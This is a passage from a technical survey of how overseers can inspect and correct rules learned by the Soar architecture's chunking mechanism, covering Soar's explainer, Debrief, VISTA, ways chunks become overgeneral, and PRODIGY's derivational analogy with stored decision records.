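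### Pausing when the agent learns

An overseer may prefer to look at a rule when the agent learns it, while the situation that produced it is still in working memory. Soar has three settings for this, all off by default. The first stops the agent after it learns any rule, the second only after it learns a rule that the explainer is watching, and the third only when Soar detects a possible problem with the learning.

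The right setting depends largely on how many rules the agent learns. Stopping for every rule is reasonable for the newer subtraction agent, which learns only a handful, but hardly for the older one. Stopping only for warnings saves the most time, but nobody looks at a bad rule that triggers no warning. Pausing and recording are separate settings, so if a user turns on the pause for every rule but not the explainer, the agent will stop at each new rule with no record of how it arose.

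None of the three settings makes the agent wait for approval. The new chunk is already among the agent's rules and can fire at once on facts other than those that produced it. If the robot with the badge were facing two closed doors with the same code, a chunk learned from the first door could immediately propose opening the second. Soar's learning settings include a limit of 50 new chunks per decision cycle, because new chunks can fire, produce more chunks and trap the agent in a loop. An overseer who needs to approve rules before they can fire would have to add that safeguard.

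A reviewer who is unsure about a new chunk could use an ordinary breakpoint as a safeguard. *Debugging guidance*, Marinier's set of tips for Soar programmers, describes two ways to stop an agent at a rule. An interrupt written into the rule's actions stops the agent after the rule has fired and made any changes. A flag on the rule stops the agent before the rule fires, and users can add the flag while the agent is running. The reviewer could flag the chunk, let the agent continue, and look at the next situation in which the chunk is about to fire. This would test the chunk on a new case as well as on the one it came from.

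Marinier also recommends a command that shows which rule created any fact currently in working memory. The command goes back only one step, but it needs no recording in advance.

### What the explainer keeps, and for how long

Recording is off by default. A user can turn it on for every chunk or only for chosen rules, and a separate setting covers temporary rules. The overhead seems modest, since, according to the manual, its writers often record everything when debugging. The greater risk is that a user may realise a record was needed only after the agent has learned the rule, when it is too late to make one.

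Soar's *trace* offers a cruder alternative to the explainer, with options to print each new rule as the agent learns it and to print the dependency analysis as it runs. These options are also off by default. The manual strongly recommends the explainer over the printed analysis, but a user can save printed text in an ordinary log.

Saving the explainer's output matters because a learned rule may outlast its explanation. The instructions for the blocks-world project tell users to run the agent with learning on, reinitialise Soar and run the agent again, to see that the second run no longer needs the substates. The learned rules therefore survive reinitialisation, which Soar's user-interface guide describes as a way to rerun a program from scratch. The documentation doesn't state whether the explainer's records also survive, and it describes no command for saving them to a file or loading them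 again. An experimental option writes statistics about the learned rules to a text file when Soar exits or reinitialises, which suggests that the developers expected the data to be lost at that point. Those statistics can't replace a trace. Until someone tests whether the records survive, the safe course is to save the graph and the text of each screen before restarting.

Records are also incomplete when the agent learns the same rule twice. Soar discards a new chunk that duplicates an existing rule. It counts the duplicates in the original chunk's statistics, but the manual mentions no record of the reasoning behind them. This usually matters little, because one common source of duplicates is a rule that matches several times in the same substate and produces the same general chunk each time. Soar stops trying to form the chunk after three such matches in a decision cycle.

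Keeping only the first episode's record could matter more if two episodes reached the same rule by different routes. Suppose the first relied on a map that later turned out to be wrong, and the second on the robot's camera. A reviewer would find only the record that involves the map, and might delete a rule that had good independent support. A reviewer could also see a sound first record and miss a later episode that reached the rule through a mistake.

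Duplicates could also help test whether a chunk is correct. The developers have planned, but not implemented, a command that would hold a chunk back when it matches, so that the agent has to reason through the problem again. If the chunk is correct, the agent should learn a duplicate of it, and Soar would flag any chunk for which this didn't happen. The command's stated purpose is to measure how much time a chunk saves, but it would come close to directly checking whether the chunk meets the manual's definition of a correct rule.

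Soar had a simpler explanation tool before the current one. In version 9.3.2, the source file *explain.cpp* contains a function that takes a chunk and the number of one of its conditions, and prints the chain of firings that put the condition there. For condition 6 of the gripper chunk, it would have printed roughly that the proposal rule matched the fact that the gripper was holding nothing, which caused the command rule to match, which caused a result. For a reviewer puzzled by one condition, this is more convenient than opening the firings one by one.

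Users had to switch on the older tool, like the current one, before the agent formed the chunk. It printed the first path it found, though a programmer noted in the file that it should print the shortest, and it stopped after 50 steps. But it copied all the information it needed, so users could still get an explanation after deleting the rule. This is valuable for oversight because someone may later question the deletion.

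### Replaying a decision afterwards

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that works out the reasons for a decision after the event instead of taking them from a stored trace. Johnson built it for TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot written in Soar, whose users needed to check that it behaved as a human pilot would. Johnson argues that explanations made from traces of rule firings tend to fail because they contain too much programming detail and too little about the subject.

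Debrief works in four steps:

1. During a mission, it notes each decision that the designer has marked as explainable, along with the facts that have changed since the previous one.
2. When a user asks about a decision, it rebuilds the situation, disconnects the agent from the flight simulator and lets it decide again, to check that it makes the same choice.
3. It removes facts from the situation one at a time and repeats the decision. If the agent now chooses differently, the missing fact mattered.
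4. It reports the facts that mattered, together with actions that the agent would have chosen under slightly different circumstances.

In Johnson's example, the pilot has shot down an enemy aircraft and a user asks why it started using its weapons. To answer, Debrief needs seven simulations with altered facts, two to find whether the other aircraft mattered and five to find what about it mattered. The reasons it gives include that the pilot had chosen its path of approach and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reports that the pilot might otherwise have flown closer. The user can then ask why the pilot believed the rules allowed an attack, and learns that the pilot had electronically identified the aircraft as hostile and a radar plane had confirmed this.

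Debrief's method needs less storage than a full trace. More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run, whereas Debrief stores several hundred chunks to remember the situations. It also gets faster with use, because Soar learns chunks from the simulations and can apply them to similar questions later.

Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for validating the agent and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question the beliefs mentioned in an explanation, so Johnson added a way to do this. The paper gives no figures and no comparison with pilots who lacked explanations, so the trial shows that experts liked the tool, but not that it helped them judge the agent more accurately or that their added confidence was warranted.

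Johnson points out that Debrief's reconstruction may also overlook a reason that depends on something being absent, such as a friendly aircraft nearby. Designers can avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Debrief also saves the situation only after the agent has selected an operator, and the operator may already have changed the facts. When a replay fails for this reason, Debrief goes back to the preceding situation and searches for a state between the two that leads to the original choice.

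The method itself leaves two further gaps. If either of two facts would have been enough for a decision, removing them one at a time doesn't change the decision, so both look irrelevant. A replay also uses the agent's current rules. If the agent has learned a new rule since the mission, or an overseer has deleted one, the replay may show why the agent would make the decision today rather than why it made it then.

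A stored trace avoids both of these gaps because it records which rules fired at the time and which facts they matched. But it doesn't show what would have happened under different conditions. For example, the gripper trace shows that a rule tested whether the gripper was raised. A reviewer could replay the run with the gripper lowered to see what the agent does then.

The trace is the better starting point for deciding whether to keep a particular chunk. Debrief deliberately leaves out which rules produced a decision, so a user could learn that the pilot fired for a bad reason and still not know which rule to remove. Replay would be more useful as a second step, to test how the agent behaves with and without the suspect rule.

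### Explaining an agent from outside

Debrief runs inside the agent it explains. *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) criticises this arrangement because it ties the explanations to one agent's design and slows the agent down. Taylor and colleagues extended VISTA, a toolkit for displaying what agents are doing, with a separate program that monitors the agent's behaviour and answers questions about it. The user can pause a recorded mission, click on an aircraft or a goal, and read why the agent is pursuing that goal and what alternatives it has.

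The separate program has no direct access to the agent's reasoning, so it combines a log of the agent's behaviour with human-written descriptions of the domain and the agent's design. These descriptions can supply the designer's purpose, which the gripper trace lacked. But nobody designed the learned rules (chunks), so the program could include a purpose for one only if someone studied the rule and wrote one.

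Taylor and colleagues tested VISTA with six software testers and six engineers who had built such agents. Each read a description of how TacAir-Soar should intercept an enemy aircraft, then watched three recorded missions and answered questions about whether the agent had behaved correctly. It behaved correctly in one mission, chose the wrong missile in another, and in the third began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed. Half of each group used a panel with explanations, and the other half used a reduced panel that showed roughly what an ordinary simulator display would.

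Most participants did well when the agent's mistake was visible in its actions. The explanations helped more when the agent did the right or nearly right thing for the wrong reason. Most participants with the full panel detected errors more consistently, and as a group they described the agent's reasoning better and were more accurate about specific times and distances.

This is the more relevant result for learned rules, since a faulty rule can also produce the right action for a long time before it causes trouble. However, each combination of panel and background had only three people, and the paper reports no scores. Unlike the reduced panel, the full panel also showed the enemy's range and bearing, the agent's goals and the mission's milestones. Some of the improvement, especially on times and distances, may have come from this extra information rather than the explanations.

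## How an accurate trace can still yield a wrong rule

A dependency trace describes one episode, but the chunk built from it applies to every later situation that matches its conditions. Even if the trace accurately records which rules fired and which facts they matched, the chunk can omit something that the outcome depended on. Soar's designers were already discussing such overgeneral chunks in 1986. The current algorithm is meant to prevent them, but Soar's manual lists six situations where chunks can still be wrong.

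### A hazard that nobody marked

Suppose the designer of the door robot adds a safety check. Rule B now proposes opening a door only if the door is openable and there is no hazard mark. Rule C now adds a hazard mark to the substate when a person is near the door, instead of copying the battery level. All three rules still match only in substates.

Nobody is around when the robot learns. Rule A marks D1 as openable, Rule C doesn't fire, and Rule B proposes opening the door. Backtracing follows the "openable" mark to Rule A's firing and collects the four facts about the door and the badge. The hazard test, however, succeeded because a fact was missing, so backtracing has no rule firing to follow. Soar drops the test and learns the same chunk as before, which requires only a closed door and a badge with a matching code.

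The next day, a person is standing behind the door. The chunk matches immediately and proposes opening the door. Because the robot has a proposal, it reaches no impasse and creates no substate, so Rule C never fires. The robot opens the door on the person. Without the chunk, Rule C would have added the hazard mark at the same time as Rule A marked the door openable, and Rule B would not have matched.

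Soar can keep a test for absence if it concerns the superstate, because the chunk can repeat the test there. It has no general way to keep a test for the absence of a substate fact. Here it would have to work out that only Rule C could have added a hazard mark, and that Rule C fires only when a person is near the door. If other rules marked hazards for smoke or wet floors, the chunk would have to exclude those circumstances too, and the designer could add another such rule later.

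The explainer's statistics would show that the reasoning tested for the absence of a substate fact. The record also names Rule B, so a reviewer can print that rule and see that the chunk has no equivalent of its hazard test. But Rule C isn't in the trace, because it didn't fire. To learn what counts as a hazard, the reviewer has to search the agent's other rules for those that create hazard marks.

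The same warning can appear for harmless chunks. For example, a rule may test for absence only to avoid repeating some bookkeeping, and dropping that test does no damage. Soar therefore allows chunks that trigger the warning by default. A designer can turn on a filter that rejects them, and the robot would then check for people every time, but it would also have to repeat the reasoning. According to the manual, such tests are so common in some agents that the filter prevents any learning.

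Changing the agent's design can preserve both the check and the speed. The simplest change is to have Rule B test directly that no person is near the door. Because this is a fact about the superstate, the chunk will then include it as a condition.

The manual also suggests making the missing fact a result, which here means having Rule C write its hazard mark in the superstate. The new chunk would then require the superstate to contain no hazard mark. But if Rule C still matched only in substates and had never fired during learning, nothing would add the mark when a person appeared, and the robot would still open the door. Rule C therefore has to run in the superstate as well, so that the mark appears whether or not the robot has reached an impasse.

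Another option is to test for a positive fact instead of an absence. If the robot's sensors report how many people are near the door, a rule can mark the way as clear when the number is zero, and Rule B can require that mark. Backtracing can then follow that rule's firing, and the chunk will require a count of zero.

### What Soar blocks, flags and lets through

The table compares this problem with the other five.

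| Source of the error | What the chunk loses | What the record shows | What Soar does by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the absence of a substate fact | The test | A warning in the chunk's statistics | Lets it through; a filter is available |
| Reasons for choosing an operator | Facts that made one option better or worse than another | No statistic | Leaves the reasons out; a setting includes them |
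| Operator chosen at random | The other possible outcomes | No statistic | Blocks it or lets it through, depending on which page is right |
| Result that depends on having exhausted the options | The fact that the agent tried everything else | A count of chunks that Soar skipped | Rejects a chunk with no conditions, but can let through later chunks that rely on the result |
| Several facts collapsed into one | The fact that several matches produced only one result | No statistic | Lets it through |
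| Knowledge recalled from long-term memory | The recalled fact and the reason for recalling it | A count of affected chunks, and the recall itself in the trace | Lets it through |

Soar's documentation is inconsistent about some of these defaults. The manual says that Soar detects random choices and does not add the resulting chunk, but the reference page for the chunk command says that the filter for random choices is not yet enabled and that Soar currently allows such chunks. The same page's summary of settings shows the tracing of operator preferences as on by default, while its text and the manual both describe it as off. The summary also includes a switch for recalled knowledge that the text describes as not yet enabled.

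Printing the current settings would show how a particular copy of Soar is configured, but not whether every setting works. For random choices, it would be more informative to run a short test in which an agent chooses at random between two equally good options in a substate, and see whether it learns a chunk.

### Reasons for choosing an operator

By default, backtracing ignores most rules that compare operators, but it follows rules that require or prohibit an operator because they determine whether the operator is allowed.

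Leaving out the other comparisons can produce a wrong chunk. The manual gives the example of an operator marked as "worst", which the agent selects only when no alternatives remain. Suppose the robot needs to leave a building and one of the exits sets off an alarm. In a substate, it tries the other exits, finds them blocked, and chooses the one with the alarm. The resulting chunk recommends that exit because it leads outside, but has no condition requiring the others to be blocked. The next day, the robot may set off the alarm even though the front door is open.

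A designer can turn on a setting that makes Soar trace these preferences too. Soar then goes through the steps by which it selected the operator and keeps the preferences that mattered at each one. This produces more specific chunks and slows Soar down. Even this fuller trace can omit a reason, because if two rules gave the same kind of preference for the same operator, Soar keeps only the first it encounters to avoid making the chunk too specific. A designer can instead write an important restriction as a prohibition. If a rule prohibits blocked exits, the fact that an exit was blocked can become a condition of the chunk even with the setting off.

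This setting also affects the temporary rules that Soar builds when learning is off. They can also be overgeneral if they omit the reasons for choosing an operator, so an agent that learns nothing permanent can still use overgeneral rules.

*A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes a subtraction agent with nine basic operators, such as writing a digit or moving to the next column. The agent treated a problem as solved once every column contained an answer, right or wrong, so correct answers depended on choosing operators well. It reached them because it received advice about which operators to evaluate first. From these episodes it learned rules such as borrowing when the bottom digit is larger than the top one. With only one or two such rules per operator, it could solve any subtraction problem with a positive answer.

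The borrowing rule is sound, but its conditions mention only the digits and the operator the agent is trying to apply, not the advice that made the answer correct. Bad advice could have produced a bad rule by the same process, and the agent's own test for success would have accepted it.

In another version of the agent, the steps were arranged in a strict hierarchy. Once the agent had learned chunks for them, it wrote all the answers and borrowing marks at the same time. The answers were right, but the steps were no longer done in order. Rosenbloom and colleagues dealt with this by turning learning off for the parts of the task that interacted with the outside world.

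### Random choices

A chunk that always repeats the outcome of a random choice might do no harm if a robot is choosing between two equally good corridors. But if a security robot chooses at random so that intruders cannot predict its route, the chunk makes the route predictable, even though each route is acceptable on its own.

The same problem arises when an agent chooses using numeric preferences, which estimate the future reward from each operator. Laird reports that Soar does not use chunking for such decisions, but that there are plans to add these chunks once the agent has enough experience to make them very likely to be correct. One episode is currently supposed to be enough to justify a chunk, but a reviewer of one of the planned chunks would also need to know how many episodes supported it and how often their results conflicted.

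Chunks can also create numeric preferences. The reasoning in the substate supplies the initial number, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour in response to rewards, can change it later. The trace explains where the rule and its initial number came from, but not the number after reinforcement learning has changed it.

### Results that depend on having tried everything

Sometimes the only sign that an agent has finished is that it has nothing left to try. Suppose the robot is in a substate, searching every cupboard for a key. When no cupboards remain, it reaches another impasse and opens a further substate. A rule matches this new substate and records "no key here" in the one above.

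That rule tested only whether the new substate existed, not any fact in the state above, so a chunk based on it would have no conditions, and Soar rejects such a chunk. But the robot still has the "no key here" fact and can reason from it. If it decides to fetch a key from the office, Soar may learn a chunk that sends it there whenever it needs a key, without searching the cupboards first.

For this situation, Soar offers designers a special marker that the manual calls "a bit of a hack". If the rule that detects the end of the search tests the marker, Soar builds no chunk from that result or from later results that depend on it. The designer has to remember to include the test. The agent-wide statistics list separate counts for chunks that Soar skipped because of the marker and chunks it skipped because the reasoning tested nothing in the superstate. A nonzero second count suggests that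 a marker may be missing.

### Several facts collapsed into one

An agent may need to know only that at least one of several things is true. Suppose a hospital agent orders one dose of a painkiller if a patient has any symptom on a list. In a substate, one rule fires for each listed symptom the patient has and marks the patient as needing pain relief. If the patient has three of the symptoms, the rule fires three times, but each firing creates the same fact, so working memory contains only one mark. A second rule matches the mark and orders one dose.

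The chunk links the symptom directly to the order, so it orders a dose whenever a patient has a symptom on the list. If a patient has three of these symptoms, the chunk matches three times and creates three separate orders. A reviewer could easily approve this chunk without noticing that it fires too many times, since it looks like an accurate summary and fires only for patients who need the drug.

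Soar has no working filter or statistic for this problem. The designer can avoid it by putting the "needs pain relief" mark in the superstate. Soar then learns one chunk that creates the mark and another that orders a dose when the mark is present. Three symptoms still produce only one mark, so Soar orders only one dose.

### Knowledge recalled from long-term memory

Soar's semantic memory stores general facts, such as maps and the meanings of words, outside working memory. If an agent retrieves such a fact directly into a substate, backtracing treats it as part of the substate. The chunk therefore doesn't require the fact, even if all the reasoning depended on it.

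Suppose the robot recalls that the kitchen is beyond the east door and learns a chunk that sends it through that door when someone asks it to go to the kitchen. If the kitchen later moves and the robot updates its memory, the chunk will still send it east. The robot has the correct fact but never looks it up, because the chunk prevents the impasse that would have triggered the lookup.

The trace also shows which memory Soar retrieved, but chunking has no access to why Soar chose it. Laird explains that when several memories match a request, Soar favours those that the agent has used recently or often, and those related to its current situation. An agent that has recently dealt with money may recall a financial institution when it needs the meaning of "bank". An agent in a canoe would be more likely to recall the side of a river. A chunk learned in the first situation could apply the financial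 meaning in the second.

Designers can reduce the problem by retrieving knowledge into a higher state, so that the chunk includes it as a condition. Soar's chapter on semantic memory also describes a setting for storing new memories that helps chunking trace them consistently with later versions of the memory.

Some designers take advantage of the missing condition. An agent that learns from instructions shouldn't need to hear them again each time it does the task, so a chunk that required the instruction to be present would be useless. The manual describes a technique in which the agent stores the instruction, recalls it in a substate and learns a chunk there. To keep the chunk from being too general, the rules that use the instruction must also check the corresponding facts in the superstate. If the instruction is to press a button when a red light is on, the rules must check that the light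 is on. Otherwise, the agent may learn to press the button all the time.

A reviewer therefore can't count every chunk that used recalled knowledge as an error. In an agent that learns from instructions, nearly every useful chunk might have used it.

### Learning from premises that the system barely believed

In all of these cases, the agent at least treated its premises as true. In 1990, Rosenbloom and Aasman showed in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* how chunking could turn premises that an agent had little or no reason to believe into rules that it relied on. They did this on purpose, so that Soar could learn facts that did not follow from what it already knew.

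Rosenbloom and Aasman give the example of a system that is told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The system believes that dolphins are fish, but it can also explain the fact by reasoning that dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. They call this a rationalisation, a plausible explanation that can include doubtful steps. The system could have constructed the explanation before hearing about Fred, but would have had little reason to believe it. The information about Fred makes the explanation more credible, and the system learns a rule from it.

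The researchers considered calculating how far to believe each learned rule from the credibility of the premises and the example, but they chose a simpler approach in Soar. The agent generates possible explanations in a substate where it treats nothing as established, then uses the example to select which explanation to learn from. The resulting rule belongs to the state above, where the agent trusts whatever its rules retrieve, so belief in effect goes straight from zero to one.

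This works only if the system's explanations for true statements are plausible, as Rosenbloom and Aasman require. An example can confirm a conclusion without confirming the steps that led to it. If the system had explained Fred's warm blood by assuming that all large sea animals are warm-blooded, the example would have fitted just as well, and the system could later have misclassified whale sharks.

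A chunk learned this way looks the same as one based on well-established facts. A trace would be very useful here because it would show the step about dolphins or sea animals, which a reviewer could then check. But it would record only that a rule supplied the step. The reviewer would also have to know that the rule came from the part of the agent that generates possibilities rather than the part that stores beliefs.

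Rosenbloom and Aasman also used the method to learn a concept from several examples. Their system had to work out what made an object "good":

1. It learned that a large wheeled square was good, and stored a rule listing every description that fitted, from the specific ("wheeled", "square") to the general ("mobile", "any shape").
2. It learned that a large tracked ellipse was also good, and added four rules that withdrew the descriptions "wheeled", "polygon", "regular" and "square".
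3. It learned that a large stationary rectangle was not good, and added a rule that withdrew "any" as a description of the object's mobility.

The remaining descriptions required a good object to be mobile, allowed it to be any shape, and left open whether it had to be large. This conclusion is spread over six rules, the first of which still includes the rejected descriptions. A reviewer who read only that rule and its trace would get an outdated idea of what the system had learned.

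### Recovering from a wrong rule

The system added five rules instead of correcting its first because Soar can run its rules but cannot examine them. Laird faced the same limitation when trying to help agents recover from mistakes (*Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, 1988). Chunking doesn't modify existing rules or analyse the agent's long-term memory, so his approach corrects the agent's decisions and leaves the faulty knowledge in place. He demonstrated it for knowledge about choosing operators, without changing Soar, and presented extensions for other kinds of knowledge.

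Rosenbloom and colleagues describe how this worked in Robo-Soar, which controlled a robot arm using a camera. It could plan how to move blocks and predict where they should be after each action. When it failed to pick up a triangular prism, it recovered and learned to avoid the failure in future. Laird et al. (1990), in *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*, used chunking with a similar arm and camera to correct and extend an agent's knowledge with outside help. An agent can reasonably discover that a rule is wrong by dropping a block, but guidance matters when the mistake would be too harmful to learn from, such as hitting a person with a door.

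Suppose someone guides the door robot to learn a second rule that rejects opening a door when a person is near. The robot will now behave safely, although the faulty chunk and its record haven't changed. A reviewer who looked only at the faulty chunk might think the robot was still dangerous. A worse mistake would be to delete the second rule as an unnecessary special case, which would bring the danger back.

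Deleting the faulty chunk doesn't fully solve the problem either. If Rules B and C stay the same, the robot will learn the chunk again the next time it reaches a closed door with nobody nearby. The fault may have spread to chunks built on this one, such as a rule that makes the robot prefer the corridor with the door. To remove the problem permanently, the overseer has to correct the original rules, then find and delete every chunk that depended on the faulty one.

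### Correct rules that are slow to use

A chunk can be correct and still slow an agent down. In their work on the grid problem, Kim and Rosenbloom call a learned rule "expensive" if using it takes more computation than the problem solving it replaced. They found three sources of this extra computation, all involving information lost during learning. Two are the loss of preferences between operators and of the reasoning's branching structure.

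The third arises because Soar normally combines equivalent results and processes them once. In the grid, for example, the system could reach point E from point A through either B or D. During problem solving, both routes lead to the same fact, that the system is at E, and Soar can continue reasoning from there once. But a learned rule that covers the whole route has to keep track of both ways to reach E. This resembles the problem with the painkillers, except that here the agent only wastes time.

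The work of matching a rule grows quickly with the length of the route. The connections that Kim and Rosenbloom list allow six two-move routes from A. On a larger grid where every point has four neighbours, there would be more than a million ten-move routes from each point, and the agent might have to search a large share of them each time it tried to match a rule learned from a single ten-move solution.

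Other researchers had already shown that a system could learn more than a million rules while its matching time grew more slowly than the number of rules. The remaining danger was therefore individual rules that are slow to match. Kim and Rosenbloom were particularly concerned about agents that learn without supervision and must respond in real time. Such an agent might be faster on average after learning but still slow down disastrously at a critical moment.

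They developed a version of the learning method that keeps the lost information, and proved that using any rule it learns never takes more computation than the original problem solving. In a small test, this version eliminated the slowdowns in several tasks known to produce rules that require a lot of computation. Its rules are somewhat less general, because rules that include the preferences between operators apply in fewer situations. Tracing those preferences can also prevent errors like the one with the alarmed exit, so a designer worried about either speed or correctness has a reason to accept narrower rules.

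The explainer's statistics include the number of conditions in a chunk but not how long the chunk takes to match. To find a slow-matching rule, a reviewer would have to time the agent with and without it, preferably in a situation with many partial matches.

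## How PRODIGY stores the reasons for its decisions and checks them on reuse

PRODIGY stores the reasons for its decisions with the solution, so it can test them against a new problem and make a different decision where a reason no longer holds. A Soar chunk, by contrast, fires whenever its conditions match, even if the reasoning behind it would no longer be valid.

### Reusing the reasoning as well as the solution

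This approach, derivational analogy, grew out of the shortcomings of an earlier program, ARIES, which solved a new problem by finding a similar old one and adjusting the old sequence of actions until it solved the new one. ARIES did well on algebra and route planning, but it was far more complex than its designer, Carbonell, had expected, and it did not take into account the reasons for the actions it copied.

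In 1983 Carbonell proposed copying the line of reasoning instead. In his example, a programmer has written quicksort, a standard sorting method, in Pascal and now needs it in Lisp. The two programs may look so different that translating the Pascal step by step would produce bad Lisp, but most of the decisions behind the first program still apply. The programmer will again split the data and sort the parts separately, but may store the data in a list instead of an array. Later decisions that don't depend on this change, such as variable names, can stay the same. Carbonell compares copying a solution to working from someone else's Pascal code, and copying the line of reasoning to having written the code oneself.

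For this to work, the system has to record a good deal while it solves the first problem. Carbonell's list includes:

- how the problem broke down into subgoals
- the alternatives at each decision, and the reasons for the choice
- where each false path began, why it looked promising and why it failed
- which later decisions depended on which earlier ones
- any assumptions that the problem statement doesn't mention, such as the cooperation of another agent

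If the system never solves the problem, it should store its closest attempt and what stopped it. For a false path, the system stores only the start and the reason the path failed. The size of a derivation therefore depends on the length of the reasoning that led to the solution, not on how much the system searched.

### What a decision record contains

Veloso and Carbonell built the method into NoLimit, a version of PRODIGY's planner that can switch between unfinished goals. While searching for a plan, NoLimit has to decide:

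- which unfinished goal to work on
- which operator to use for that goal
- which objects to use the operator on
- whether to apply an operator that is ready or carry on with other goals
- whether to continue, suspend or abandon the current line of search
- after a failure, which earlier choice to go back to

A stored derivation contains only the steps on the path that succeeded. Each step selects a goal, selects an operator together with its objects, or applies an operator. The planner attaches a record to each:

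| Part of the record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Choice | The goal or operator that the planner selected |
| Alternatives | The other goals or operators it could have selected |
| What happened to them | Not tried, or abandoned for a stated cause |
| Reason for the choice | A user's instruction, a control rule, an earlier derivation, or an arbitrary pick |
| Purpose | The operator that needs this goal, or the goal that this operator achieves |

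The purpose entries link each step to the final goal, much as Soar's dependency traces link rule firings to a result.

NoLimit recognises three causes of failure: no operator can achieve a goal it needs, the search returns to a situation it has already reached, or a goal becomes its own subgoal. It also abandons paths that look unpromising, for example because they have grown too long. A record of an abandoned path is weaker evidence against an option than a record of failure, since a longer search might have succeeded.

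Veloso and Carbonell caution that a recorded cause explains why the path that began with an alternative failed, but the alternative itself may have had little to do with the failure. They describe the link between the two as the best attribution they have so far. Suppose a planner sends a van north, later picks a closed bridge, and then drops the whole northern route because the search has grown too long. The record could list going north as a failed option and the closed bridge as the cause, even if another bridge nearby was open. A reviewer should therefore investigate a recorded cause before relying on it.

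### How a failed flight enters the record

In the rocket problem, where the rocket and both objects start at A, the search goes roughly as follows:

1. To get the first object to B, the planner has to unload it there. This requires the object to be in the rocket and the rocket to be at B.
2. The rocket is still at A, so the planner loads the first object.
3. Two goals are now open: getting the rocket to B and getting the second object to B. The planner chooses the rocket and flies it to B.
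4. When the planner turns to the second object, it has to load it at A. This requires the rocket to be at A, and no operator can bring it back.
5. The planner returns to the choice in step 3 and works on the second object instead. It loads that object, flies the rocket and unloads both.

The derivation keeps the corrected choice, with this record attached:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
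| Choice | Get the second object to B |
| Alternative | Get the rocket to B |
| What happened to it | Abandoned, because no operator can get the rocket to A |
| Purpose | Complete the problem as a whole |

The planner discovered the dead end while trying to load the second object, but in this case the record correctly attributes it to the earlier decision that caused it. A reader still has to work out why the rocket would need to be at A, using the entries for loading the second object. The record does not include the general lesson that everything should be on board before the flight. PRODIGY benefits from that lesson only when it tests the stored cause of failure in a new problem.

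### Following a stored derivation

PRODIGY replays a stored derivation to solve a new problem, whereas Debrief reran an old decision to explain it. At each step, the planner tests whether the operator's preconditions hold and whether there is still a reason for the step. If both tests succeed, it copies the step. Otherwise, it can make a different choice and then return to the stored derivation, or it can make the missing condition a new goal, achieve it, and continue from where it stopped.

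In Carbonell's original proposal, the system would also check whether an old decision could be justified in a new way before changing it. It would keep the derivation even if one decision changed, because later decisions might not depend on that one. It would give up once most of the old decisions had failed, with the exact threshold to be determined by experiment.

Replay also uses the records of failure. The planner can skip an option that failed before if the cause of the failure is still present, and reconsider it if the cause is gone. Veloso and Carbonell gave NoLimit four objects to move, with the derivation from the two-object problem as a guide. NoLimit checked the stored cause of failure, that no operator can get the rocket to A, and found that it still held, so it delayed the flight until all four objects were loaded.

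They timed the planner on problems with two, three and four objects:

| Objects to move | From scratch | Guided by two-object derivation | Guided by three-object derivation | Guided by four-object derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 s | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| 3 | 14.75 s | 4.75 s | 3.25 s | 3.25 s |
| 4 | 117.5 s | 7.75 s | 7.75 s | 5.75 s |

The two-object derivation made the four-object problem about 15 times faster to solve. Solving both problems took only 12.25 seconds, including 4.5 seconds for the smaller one. However, a person had to supply the smaller problem, because PRODIGY could not yet invent easier versions of a hard problem for practice. Checking the reasons also takes time. The planner still needed 5.75 seconds when guided by its own derivation of the same four-object problem.

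The times are averages over many runs with random choices. Veloso and Carbonell say that only the relative times are meaningful, since later code ran up to 12 times faster. The rocket problem also suits the method unusually well, because the same mistake causes the trouble in every version and one stored failure is enough to prevent it.

Veloso and Carbonell distinguish replay that aims for a solution with as little planning as possible from replay that aims for the best plan. The second kind would reopen arbitrary choices and retry options that had failed for reasons that no longer applied. They fully implemented only the first kind, which they say fits observations of human planners' efficiency and errors.

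Because of this, a copied step may work without being the best one available. Arbitrary choices are a particular concern because they have no reason that could stop holding. If a delivery planner once picked truck 3 at random, replay could keep picking it for as long as it was usable. A reviewer who saw truck 3 in every plan might assume that someone had a reason for choosing it, and would have to check the first derivation to learn that the choice was random.

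### From full reuse to global divergence

Veloso and Carbonell sort the results of replay into four outcomes. Suppose a stored derivation has a robot push a box up to an open door and then through it into the next room. Replay in a similar building could go in any of these ways:

| Outcome | What happens in the new building |
|---|---|
| Full reuse | The door is open, and the planner copies every step |
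| Extension | The door is closed, so the planner adds a step to open it and then copies the rest |
| Local divergence | The door is locked for good, so the planner finds another route from there, and the earlier steps still help |
| Global divergence | The only other route starts from the far side of the room, so the robot has to push the box back first |

The planner was meant to report these outcomes to a memory manager, which would use them to improve its choice of derivations. After full reuse, the memory manager would treat the derivation as more general. After an extension, it would note the condition that made the extra steps necessary. A divergence would indicate that the memory held nothing more suitable, or that its similarity measure left out something important. Veloso and Carbonell were still working on this part in 1993.

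An overseer could use the same outcomes as a simple history of each derivation. If a derivation keeps diverging at the same step, the reason stored there probably depends on something specific to the original problem.

### Finding a derivation that fits

Replay helps only if the planner starts from a suitable derivation. Carbonell had suggested that the system start solving the new problem, then look for old ones in which it had made the same first few decisions. Veloso and Carbonell instead compared the problem descriptions before planning began.

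Their first measure counted the goals and starting facts the two problems shared, allowing any object to stand for another of the same type. The count depends on how the planner pairs the objects. Suppose one problem requires a key and a box to be in the same room, and another requires a key and a box to be in room 4 and a second key to be in room 2. Both of the first problem's goals match if the planner pairs that problem's room with room 4, but only the key goal matches if the planner pairs the room with room 2.

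This measure gives every starting fact the same weight, although many have nothing to do with the solution. The second measure counts only the facts that each matching goal needed. To find them, PRODIGY works back through the derivation from a goal to the operator that achieved it, then to that operator's preconditions, and so on until it reaches facts that were true at the start. Veloso and Carbonell call these facts the goal's footprint.

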